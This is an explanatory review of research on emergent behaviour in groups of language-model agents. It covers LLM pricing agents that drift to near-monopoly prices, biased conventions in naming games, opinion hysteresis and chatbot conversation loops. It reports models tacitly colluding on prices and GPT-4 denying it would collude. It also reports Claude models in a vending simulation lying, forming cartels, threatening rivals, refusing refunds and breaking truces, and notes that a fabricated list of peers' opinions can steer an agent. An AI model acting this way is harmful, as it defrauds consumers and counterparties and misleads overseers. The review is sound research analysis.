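The main experiment used GPT-4 and two prompts, P1 and P2, that differ by a few lines. Both include an instruction to explore many pricing strategies. P1 then repeats that the goal is profit and adds "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 invites risky or aggressive tests and includes the reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

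Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times for 300 periods and averaged the results over the last 50. Under P2, the average price was 1.69, almost halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Each seller earned 28.6 a period, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly. Sales in this version of the market are 100 times larger than in the Q-learning experiments. Under P1, prices were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

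P2 mentions that a lower price sells more, which P1 leaves out. But P1 agents agreed that this was true all 20 times the researchers asked. So the prompts differ in emphasis, and that was enough to change the price. The result was similar in auctions, where bidders reminded that lower bids mean higher profits kept 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average, while bidders reminded that higher bids win more often kept 0.6 per cent.

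A seller's price also depends on its rival's prompt. When a P1 seller competed with a P2 seller, both set prices above the competitive level. The P1 seller charged more than its rival but less than it would have against another P1 seller, and the P2 seller earned more.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.2. If both sellers in every run had charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5, so the runs must have varied a lot, or the two sellers must often have charged different prices. The check covered only P1, so it is unclear whether the wording affects the newer model as much.

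A shopkeeper could not rule out this behaviour by asking the model. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, its output was that it would not.

### Implanting a plan

P1 agents wrote about price wars more often than P2 agents. That is only a correlation, and a model's written reasoning need not be what drives its choice. Fish and colleagues therefore tested the link with a method they call implantation:

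1. Take a finished run and restore the market history as it stood just before a chosen period, from the 2nd to the 13th.
2. Delete one agent's plans and put a single sentence in their place, such as advice to "avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war".
3. Empty the agent's insights file, so that nothing in it contradicts the new plan.
4. Ask the model for a price, and compare it with the price it set at the same point in the original run.

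They did this with each of three sentences, for both sellers in all 12 periods of 42 runs, which gave 3,024 prices. The price rose by 0.039 on average, about a twelfth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The rise was 0.058 in P2 runs and 0.020 in P1 runs. In a second experiment, they implanted sentences about undercutting the rival instead, and the price fell by 0.038.

Both experiments deleted the old files, but one raised prices and the other lowered them, so the implanted text must account for the difference of 0.077 between them. This is good evidence that what an agent writes in its plans affects the price it sets next. But there was no neutral sentence for comparison, so it's hard to say how much of the rise comes from the price-war text and how much from the empty files.

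The implant experiment is weaker evidence that fear of a price war keeps prices high, because all three implanted sentences combine a worry with an instruction. An agent that reads "avoid drastic drops in our price" may keep its price up simply to follow the instruction. Implanting the same instruction without mentioning a price war would separate the two effects. Warnings about price wars were also rare in the original runs, making up 221 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans. Fish and colleagues suggest that P1 agents are inclined to avoid price wars even when they don't write about them, which would explain why the implant affected them less. Alternatively, P1 agents may have had less room to raise prices because they were already charging more.

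The method also measures only the next price, and only early in a run. To learn why a settled price persists, researchers would have to disturb a pair of models whose prices have already settled, as they did with the Q-learning sellers.

Fish and colleagues have some indirect evidence from ordinary price movements after period 100, which they interpret as consistent with rewards and punishments. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, a P1 agent's next price was about 0.01 lower, and the effect faded over several periods. Under P2, the response was about a fifth as large.

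The average response looks too weak to deter undercutting, however. Suppose both P1 sellers charge 1.80 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.65. If the coefficients hold for a cut of that size, the rival gradually lowers its price to only about 1.77, and the undercutting seller earns about 34.9 a period, up from 32.7. A large cut might trigger a much stronger response than the small price movements observed here, but testing that would require forcing a seller to make one.

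### Sellers that differ

Real competitors rarely use the same model, prompt and data. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether high prices survive such differences. They used the same market and an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and ran each condition ten times. A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

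Each seller's prompt included a discount factor, which was 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a short-sighted one that should consider only the current period. In another condition, only one seller could see its rival's past prices.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two short-sighted models | 1.47 | 0% |
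| One with the rival's prices, one without | 1.58 | 7% |
| A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion one | 1.78 | 21% |
| A model and a Q-learner with a frozen policy | 1.51 | 2% |
| A model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile. Prices fell when the sellers differed, but the experiment doesn't show that the difference was the cause. The mixed pair's price of 1.62 is close to 1.64, the midpoint between the patient pair's price and the short-sighted pair's. A short-sighted seller may pull the price down whether or not its partner is also short-sighted. A better comparison would be two sellers with the same intermediate patience. The data condition also lacks a needed comparison, a pair in which neither seller saw the other's prices. If that pair also charged about 1.58, the missing data,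 rather than the mismatch, would explain the lower price.

The agents' patience depends partly on how the prompt is worded. Fish and colleagues tried a milder instruction, telling both sellers that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. In theory, this should make a future price war less of a threat. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under P2, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times more likely to mention price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the models write more about it.

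The Q-learner results don't isolate the effect of differences between agents either. Keppo and colleagues argue that a Q-learner can't interpret a language model's attempts to signal cooperation. But frozen Q-learners also lose most of their high prices when paired with other Q-learners they did not train with, so prices may fall with a language model just because it is an unfamiliar partner.

The pair of unequal size kept its price at 1.78, but took 458 periods to settle, more than twice as long as two models of equal size. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model held its price steady and the smaller one came to follow it. So the sellers don't need to be exact copies for this to happen. But both models come from the same family and had the same instructions, so this is a weak test of how much similarity matters.

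### More sellers, and a different model

With three patient sellers, the average price rose to 2.00. With four it was 1.63, and with five it was 1.51 and had not settled after 1,000 periods. Keppo and colleagues report these prices as 36, 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive price, and conclude that collusion does not emerge with five sellers.

Those percentages all use 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under the same demand formula, the competitive price falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Compared with these prices, the sellers charged about 46, 23 and 15 per cent too much. Three sellers charged exactly their monopoly price, 2.00. Adding sellers lowered prices, but five sellers were still well short of full competition.

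The researchers also reran some conditions with GPT-5-mini, five times each. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, which is 57 per cent above the competitive price and far above the monopoly price. This is a poor result for the sellers as well as the buyers, because each seller would earn about 0.239 a period on the scale of the Q-learning experiments, barely more than the 0.223 it would earn under competition. Two short-sighted sellers charged only 1.05, just above cost, although either could have raised its profit immediately by charging more.

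This makes it hard to see the high price as a clever joint strategy. In the terms of the doorway example, the GPT-5-mini sellers may have followed their instructions, but they didn't meet their goal. How much differences between sellers lower the price also depends on the model. One short-sighted seller brought GPT-5-mini's price down to 2.00, and missing data brought it down to 2.09, both still above the monopoly price.

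An instruction to avoid collusion had a much larger effect. It lowered the patient GPT-5-mini pair's result from 2.31 to 1.04, with the model and market unchanged. This suggests that the prompt, which counts as part of the environment, can have a larger effect than everything else Keppo and colleagues varied. A regulator would also find the prompt the hardest part of the environment to check, and a firm that benefits from high prices has no reason to add such an instruction.

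### Which strategies survive a choice

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose each seller's prompt. A firm would choose its own, and might drop a strategy that rivals can exploit. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) looks for strategies that sellers would keep if they could switch.

The researchers gave GPT-5-mini different combinations of advice and practice. The advice was a warning that the rival may learn to exploit the seller, a suggestion to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it, or nothing. The practice was a record of earlier play against some opponent, or nothing. Sellers with six of these combinations then played one another for 50 periods, choosing from only four prices. The researchers compared the profits and looked for equilibria, in which neither seller would gain by switching to another combination.

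In two equilibria, both sellers used the same combination. In one, they were advised to predict the rival and practiced against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the rival's last move. In the other, they got no advice and practiced against a Q-learner that colludes and is hard to exploit. Sellers using either combination earned close to the monopoly profit, whether the rival used the same combination or the other one. So prices can stay high even when sellers choose their strategies freely, at least among these six.

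Without advice or practice, GPT-5-mini mostly charged the competitive price unless the game started at high prices. The same policy in the same market can therefore end up in either of two states, depending on the starting prices. Luo and colleagues point out that Fish and colleagues got a different result with a similar prompt. Luo's team couldn't repeat the original experiment because the older models are no longer available. The result also differs from the price of 2.31 that Keppo and colleagues got from GPT-5-mini. Their sellers had a discount factor in the prompt, up to 1,000 periods and no fixed list of prices, so the model alone doesn't determine the outcome.

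Most of the language-model strategies resembled the grim trigger, and pairs often stayed at competitive prices once cooperation had broken down. The combination with tit-for-tat practice was an exception. Against some partners, it kept trying high prices after a long spell of competition until the partner followed, so those pairs did not stay stuck at the competitive price.

Luo and colleagues also ran the test with Q-learners, which gives better evidence on differences between sellers. With equal costs, the sellers had an equilibrium in which they earned about 70 per cent of the extra profit available from full collusion. When one seller's cost was 0.8 and the other's was 1, the lower-cost seller did best with policies that collude little, and the high prices did not last. Calvano and colleagues had found that collusion survives unequal costs, but their sellers couldn't choose a different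 kind of policy.

### With and without a private channel

Sellers in all the experiments above could communicate only through their prices, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with a private channel. Three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. With the channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

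The researchers then removed every direct channel between the agents. The agents could still see a public board of listings, and they matched one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, and attributes it to the agents' similarity.

The first result is clear because the agents wrote down an agreement, but the second is harder to interpret. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under full competition, so matching prices show collusion only if they are well above the competitive level. Anthropic gives no price levels for this game and doesn't say how many runs it made. The agents may also have coordinated through the public board instead of the private channel, and removing the board as well would test that. The game didn't include a group of unlike agents for comparison, so it didn't test whether the agents' likeness mattered.

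### Leaving out part of the training

The effect of training is harder to test, because only a model's developer can change the training. The closest thing to an experiment comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which AI models run competing vending machines and can contact one another.

Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) reports that after Anthropic began training its Claude models to resist hostile agents, Claude in the Arena lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson says that Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to training in business skills, and that the behaviour disappeared from Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either.

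Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a less complete change, in which Opus 4.8 had "largely shed" power-seeking and deceptive negotiation tactics. The claim that the cartels disappeared rests on Anderson's second-hand account. The evidence supports only the claim that a drop in bad behaviour coincided with the change in training.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the component's effect, because Opus 4.8 may have differed from its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in many other ways. To measure that effect alone, Anthropic would have to train the same model twice, with and without the component, and run both in the Arena.

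Leaving out the training probably affected more than collusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, links the omission to some backsliding in how the model handles adversarial situations. Opus 4.8 was also worse at business. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that it accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and often left its machine mostly empty. It priced a Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning". Prices this high can arise without a cartel, and any drop in cartels may partly reflect a weaker grasp of business rather than a greater reluctance to collude.

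Results from later models suggest that the market alone doesn't produce cartels. When Andon Labs put Claude Fable 5 in the Arena against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. All three models faced the same kind of market, so the difference most likely comes from the models themselves. This suggests that training plays a role, but it doesn't show that the cause is the particular component Anthropic had left out of Opus 4.8's training.

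A model that joins a cartel may not keep to it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices and then broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. At one point it identified price-fixing as a possible breach of US antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar schemes. A count of cartels therefore doesn't show how long prices stayed high. When members keep breaking their agreement, the high price is an attractor only if they also keep returning to it.

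## Groups of language models that agree on a biased convention

Adding a seller to a market lowers the competitive price, so it is hard to isolate the effect of group size on prices. The naming game avoids this problem because its payoffs don't depend on the size of the group. Agents meet in pairs and try to pick the same word, and agreeing on either word earns the same payoff. But groups of language models often agree on the same word in every run, even when a single model picks both words equally often or slightly favours the other one.

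### Two letters worth the same

In each encounter, the software draws two agents at random, and each picks a word without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, including both words and the points. Agents earn no points for agreement across the whole group. The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention any others.

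Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran this game with four models, using groups of 24 agents that were all copies of one model. The groups came to agree on a single letter even when they had ten to choose from. For three of the models, this took about 15 rounds of 24 encounters each.

The researchers then limited the choice to two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, every model picked each letter about half the time. Llama 3.1, for example, picked M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials. But groups of Llama 3.1 agents agreed on M in all 40 runs, and so did groups of Llama 3. Llama 2 groups agreed on M in 36 of 40 runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups in 26. The Claude result is weak evidence, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time. A *collective bias* is a leaning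 like this that appears in a group's outcomes but not in its members' first choices.

### A preference that appears at the third encounter

The bias starts with small differences in how agents respond to their memories. After one match, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeats its letter, and after one mismatch it almost always switches to its partner's. Choices in the second encounter are therefore still balanced.

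The balance breaks in the third encounter. An agent that played M and then Q, and was mismatched both times, goes back to M with probability 0.85. An agent with the mirror-image history, Q and then M, goes back to Q with probability only 0.45. Averaged over the most likely histories, agents pick M 56 per cent of the time in their third encounter. Each extra M makes it more likely that the next partner has also met M, so the lead grows.

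The agents were neutral only when their memory was empty, the one state that the single-agent test covered. Their policy was already asymmetric in states that an agent reaches only by meeting others. Even so, early choices do not reliably predict the outcome. In their second encounter, Llama 3.1 agents picked Q slightly more often than M, so anyone forecasting from those choices would have wrongly predicted Q.

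Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested the version of Llama 3.1 that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. They found a pair of random strings on which the model was initially neutral. By the second encounter, it favoured one of them 63 per cent of the time, so fine-tuning is not necessary for the bias. The test doesn't show whether fine-tuning makes the bias stronger or weaker, because the main experiment used letters instead of these strings.

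### Agents that never change their word

To test how firmly a group holds its convention, the researchers filled every agent's memory with one letter, then made some agents, called a committed minority, play the other letter in every encounter. The table gives the size of the smallest committed minority that made the whole group switch.

| Model | Agents in the group | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
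|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A similar experiment with people put the threshold at about 25 per cent. For the Llama models, M was harder to overturn than Q. Llama 3.1 groups that started in full agreement on Q moved to M even without committed agents, so agreement on Q was not an attractor for them. Without committed agents, groups of the other models stayed with whichever letter they had agreed on.

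The thresholds are rough estimates. The researchers made ten runs for each condition, or three for Llama 3. For the other models, they counted a switch only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

### A toy model of the tipping point

A simpler rule shows how a slight asymmetry can decide the outcome. Suppose each agent looks at the latest choices of three random members of a large group and copies the majority. There is one exception. If only one of the three chose A, the agent still picks A with probability $t$. When a share $a$ of the group is on A, an agent picks A with probability

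$$a^3 + 3a^2(1-a) + 3t\,a(1-a)^2.$$

The three terms cover samples with three, two and one As. Subtracting $a$ gives the rate at which the share changes:

$$\dot a = a(1-a)\big[(2-3t)\,a - (1-3t)\big].$$

The share stands still if everyone is on A, if everyone is on B, or if

$$a = \frac{1-3t}{2-3t}.$$

This last value is the tipping point, the border between the two basins of attraction. It is 0.50 when $t=0$ and falls to 0.41 when $t=0.1$, so an evenly split group then drifts to A. The cause of this drift would be hard to spot in any one agent, because each picks A only about 54 per cent of the time at an even split.

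At $t=\tfrac13$ the tipping point reaches zero, and agreement on B stops being stable. Suppose one agent in a large group that agrees on B switches to A. It appears in three samples on average before it chooses again, and each of those samples leads to an A with probability $t$. One A therefore produces an average of $3t$ new ones, so A spreads if $t>\tfrac13$ and dies out if $t<\tfrac13$.

The same equation can include committed agents. With $t=0$, they can overturn either convention if they make up just over 11 per cent of the group. With $t=0.1$, it takes 6.7 per cent to overturn B but 12.8 per cent to overturn A. At $t=\tfrac13$, overturning B requires no committed agents, which matches what happened to Llama 3.1 groups on Q. The toy model reproduces the asymmetry between the thresholds but not their values, since real agents weigh up to five encounters, and each model weighs them differently.

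### Whether the models already knew the game

The game is well known in social science, and language models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may be reproducing published results. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most models identified it as a coordination game and advised repeating a word after a match. Fewer predicted that all players would settle on the same word.

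*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports that when the original team asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, they always answered one player. Keeping the first letter that matches works well for two players, but in a group it would prevent agreement, because different pairs match on different letters. The agents didn't use this strategy. After one match and then one mismatch, Llama 3.1 dropped its letter at least 84 per cent of the time.

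Knowledge of the game might explain why groups agree, but not why they agree on M, because no textbook favours that letter. A policy has the same attractors even if the models learned it from textbooks. The objection matters more for predicting behaviour in other situations, because models that coordinate well only because they recognise a famous game may behave differently in a task that doesn't resemble it.

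### A table of every possible memory

In August 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, in which Ariel Flint, who published the first study as Flint Ashery, and three colleagues varied the size of the group. They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman" or "Black" and "White", taken mostly from a benchmark of social stereotypes.

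Querying a model at every encounter would make large groups too expensive, so the researchers recorded each policy in advance. An encounter has four possible outcomes, because each of the two agents can play either word. An agent that remembers up to five encounters can therefore be in

$$1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1024 = 1365$$

different memory states. A language model generates text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. The prompt fixed the place where the chosen word would appear, so the researchers could read the probabilities of the two words directly for each of the 1,365 states. In the simulations, agents then drew their words from this table.

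To check this shortcut, the researchers in the 2025 preprint compared the table with 1,000 ordinary text answers in each of 64 states, using Phi-4 with a memory of three encounters. The two differed significantly at the 5 per cent level in four states, and chance would produce about three such differences.

### Amplified, created and reversed

With 24 agents, Flint and colleagues found three ways in which a group can depart from its members' first choices:

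- **Amplification.** Single agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups leaned further the same way.
- **Creation.** Single agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups mostly agreed on "African".
- **Reversal.** Single agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups mostly agreed on "gay".

Both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 showed all three patterns on these pairs. The standard mathematical version of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed bias, produces only amplification. The other two patterns depend on how an agent's preference changes with its memory.

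The direction of the bias also depends on the model. Groups of QwQ-32B agents or of Phi-4 agents tended to agree on "her", while groups of GPT-4o agents or of Llama 3.1 agents tended to agree on "his", although single agents of all four models made nearly the same first choices.

### Why larger groups are more predictable

When three GPT-4o agents played with "White" and "African", they agreed on "African" with probability 0.599. This probability rose to 0.720 with ten agents, 0.981 with 100, and 1.00 (to three significant figures) with 1,000. The policy table was the same for all four group sizes.

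The toy model suggests why. When $t=0.1$, the tipping point is at 0.41 whatever the size of the group. If everyone's first choice is a coin toss, a group of ten has a 38 per cent chance of starting below it, a group of 100 about 4 per cent, and a group of 1,000 roughly one in 100 million. Random first choices can therefore put a small group in the wrong basin, but they average out in a large group, so the small asymmetry determines the outcome.

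The group size at which the outcome becomes certain ranged from two agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". Group size can also change which word is favoured. Llama 3.1 groups agreed mainly on "gay" only when they had at least six members, so a test with five agents would not have predicted the result with six.

### The limit of a very large group

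For very large groups, the researchers replaced the simulation with an equation. This approach, called mean-field analysis, ignores chance and tracks only the share $x_k$ of agents in each memory state $k$:

$$\dot x_k = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i x_j - x_k.$$

Here $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent in state $i$ moves to state $k$ after meeting an agent in state $j$. The sum counts agents arriving in state $k$, and the last term counts agents leaving it.

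Full agreement on either word is a resting point. To test its stability, the researchers calculated how fast a small deviation grows or shrinks, the same test used for the robots that stopped in the wrong shape. The group returns to agreement if the rate is negative and moves away if it is positive. In the toy model with $t=0.1$, the rates are −0.7 for B and −1 for A.

| Model and words | Rate at the first word | Rate at the second word |
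|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: White, African | −0.616 | −0.918 |
| Llama 3.1: White, African | +0.433 | −0.453 |
| Llama 3.1: less, more | +0.207 | +0.169 |

In the simulations, large groups of either model always agree on "African", but these figures from the preprint show that they do so for different reasons. For Llama 3.1, "White" is unstable, so "African" is the only word the group can settle on. For GPT-4o, both words are stable, and the group reaches "African" because starting with empty memories puts it in that word's basin of attraction. A GPT-4o group that began in agreement on "White" would stay with it.

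In the third case, both agreements are unstable. Small Llama 3.1 groups can still agree on "less" or "more" by chance, but large ones continue to use a mixture of the two, and their agents keep losing points for mismatches. Unlike groups that agree on a biased convention, these large groups fail at their own goal.

### What varied and what stayed fixed

The experiments varied group size and model separately. For GPT-4o with "White" and "African", the policy stayed fixed while the group grew, so the rise from 0.599 to 1.00 must come from group size, which is part of the environment. In the comparison of "her" and "his", the size stayed at 24 while the model changed, so the difference must come from the policies. The policy and the rules of the game created the two GPT-4o conventions, and group size only affected how reliably a group with no memories ended up in one basin rather than the other.

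Every group consisted of copies of one model, so the study can't show what a mixed group would do. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the prompt asked for the answer before the reason. A newer model that reasons before it answers might respond to its memory differently. In a smaller test, agents also exchanged short justifications for their words. Larger groups again became more biased and more predictable, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversal also occurs there.

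The bias is also internal to the game, where the words don't refer to anyone and every agent has the same rules and incentives, unlike a committee whose members each hold part of the relevant information. Agreement on "gay" rather than "straight" is therefore weak evidence of how the same models would treat people. Flint and colleagues don't claim that either outcome is better. They use "misalignment" to mean a gap between the group's outcome and its members' first preference, and that outcome would still satisfy someone who only wanted the agents to match.

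### When agents meet the same neighbours

In these simulations, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same policies but placed up to 100,000 agents on networks where each agent could meet only its neighbours.

In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. Its groups of 5,000 or more always chose "she" over "he" when any two agents could interact, but when each agent had exactly four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. The reversal became more consistent as groups grew, so it wasn't due to chance.

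Changing the network could also end a permanent disagreement. Groups of 1,000 or more Llama 3.1 agents never agreed on "young" or "old" when everyone could meet, but with four fixed neighbours they agreed in every run. Agreement disappeared again when the researchers reshuffled the connections before each encounter, so that agents still had four neighbours but did not keep the same ones. Agreement therefore required lasting neighbours, not just a small number of them. The disagreement over "young" and "old" depended on both the agents' policy and free mixing. The disagreement over "more" and "less" is better explained by the policy itself, because no network produced agreement in groups of 5,000 or more.

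The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also depends on their position. On a network where a few agents have many connections, the median threshold was 3 per cent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they held the worst-connected ones. Tests in which all agents can meet can also overstate how stable a convention is. For QwQ-32B, the median share of randomly placed committed agents needed to overturn the weaker word was 23 per cent when all agents could meet, but 7 per cent when each had four neighbours. For Llama 3.1, however, the stronger words were harder to overturn on networks.

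### A thousand agents that see everyone

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) covers another study of large groups, which made the news in the same month as Flint's but had different researchers and a different design. An early version of the study is *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024). The agents had no memory and earned no points. Each agent in turn saw a list of everyone else's current opinion and chose between two options that gave it no reason to prefer either.

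For nearly every model, the chance of choosing the first option followed one curve:

$$P(m) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\big].$$

Here $m$ is the lead of the first option, from −1 (nobody chooses it) to 1 (everybody does). The number $\beta$, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the crowd. Suppose three quarters of the group favour the first option, so $m=0.5$. With $\beta=2$, the next agent picks it with probability 0.88, so the majority grows. With $\beta=1$, the probability is 0.73, just below the current share of 0.75, so the majority shrinks.

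In this study, agreement was harder to reach in larger groups. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

Here, a larger group gives each agent a longer list, and for most models $\beta$ falls as the list grows. In the naming game, an agent sees one partner at a time however large the group is, so adding agents does not change the form of its observations. The result here therefore does not necessarily contradict the naming game, where larger groups became more certain. Researchers who report that group size matters need to say whether the agents' view of the group changed too.

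### Opinions that outlast the pressure

The committed agents in the naming game stayed in the group, so those tests couldn't show whether the new convention would survive without them. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, took them out again. They used the design with the visible list, nine models (including GPT-5 mini) and 100 pairs of opinions on which a model might have a preference. The curve needed one more number, a bias $h$:

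$$P(m) = \tfrac12\big\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\big\}.$$

When $\beta=2$ and $h=0.1$, an agent that sees an even split picks the favoured opinion 60 per cent of the time, and a large group that starts evenly split moves towards it. But if the whole group starts on the other opinion, about 96 per cent stay there. For $\beta=2$, a group can stay on the disfavoured opinion in this way as long as the bias is below 0.27. In simulations with 20 pairs per model, the formula for this limit separated the groups that stayed on the disfavoured opinion from those that left it.

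The researchers used Gemma 3 27B for the perturbation test. From an even start, its groups always moved towards "gender self-identification" and away from "biological sex classification". When the researchers added 35 agents committed to "biological sex classification" to a group of 50 and later removed them, the 50 stayed with that opinion. In the test of "renewable energy" against "non-renewable energy", the group went back to "renewable energy" even after the researchers had added and removed 225 agents committed to "non-renewable energy".

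The first result is hysteresis, in which a group keeps an opinion after the influence that produced it is gone, as internet traffic can stay on a backup link after the main link returns. Hysteresis was possible for more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 30 per cent with GPT-5 mini. The researchers call such states misaligned, by which they mean any opinion that the group would not have reached from an even split, even a preference between cats and dogs.

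These agents have no memory, so the only record of the earlier pressure is the list of current opinions in the prompt. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues point out that agents respond to the majority they see, whether or not it is real. An attacker could therefore get the same answer from a single agent by showing it a made-up list of peers' opinions.

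## Chatbots that talk to each other and fall into loops

In the opinion experiments, each agent chose between two fixed options after reading a list of the others' choices. Two chatbots talking to each other can write anything, and each one reads the transcript they have produced together. If nobody interrupts them, they still tend to end up in a few recognisable states, such as writing mystical poetry, saying goodbye endlessly or repeating the same sentence to each other.

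### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

In May 2025, Anthropic described such a state in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour and risks. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them only an open-ended prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations were about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

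Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The word "consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average. Some of the other averages are misleading. For example, the spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 total.

The last stage depends on a set-up that keeps the conversation going. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. They discussed consciousness and thanked each other as before, but said goodbye without reaching the spiritual stage.

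The bliss state also appeared outside open-ended chat, in automated tests of Claude's behaviour that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13 per cent of these conversations reached it within 50 turns, including one that began with plans for a criminal network on the dark web. So the basin of attraction includes some very distant starting points.

### How reasonable replies add up

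Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the behavior to small biases that accumulate. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, open-minded and curious, and a character like that is slightly inclined to talk about consciousness and bliss. This hardly shows with a human user, but it builds up when two copies of Claude talk to each other.

A toy rule shows how. Suppose the warmth of each reply is 1 plus nine tenths of the warmth of the message it answers:

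$$w_{t+1} = 1 + 0.9\,w_t.$$

A user who writes neutral messages, with a warmth of 0, gets replies with a warmth of 1. But if two copies of the chatbot answer each other, the warmth goes from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71 and approaches 10. It is 5.2 after seven replies and 9.6 after 30. Each reply is at most 1 warmer than the message before it, so a reader who checked the replies one at a time would see nothing odd.

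Other good habits can feed back in the same way. Answering thanks with thanks is polite, but if both chatbots do it, the thanking never stops. Accepting a plan and adding one improvement is useful, but if both do it, the plan is never finished.

This rule can't be the whole explanation, because a chatbot's replies can escalate even when its partner never warms up. Anthropic later tested something close to this by repeatedly sending Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, nothing but the word "hi". According to the model's system card, the model remarked on the pattern in some confusion for the first seven or so replies. It then settled on something like a serial story and made it more and more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to "hi" or one or two emoji. The user's side never changed, so the escalation must have come from the growing transcript, nearly all of which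 the model had written itself. A second chatbot may speed up this kind of drift, but it isn't necessary.

Experiments modelled on the telephone game replace conversation with a chain of language models, each of which receives a text, writes a new one from it and passes that on. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) uses this design and takes its definition of an attractor from research on human culture. An attractor in this sense is a form that texts approach from a broad range of starting points because each retelling changes them in a non-random direction. Because researchers can choose the starting texts, they can map a basin of attraction more directly than they can with open-ended chats.

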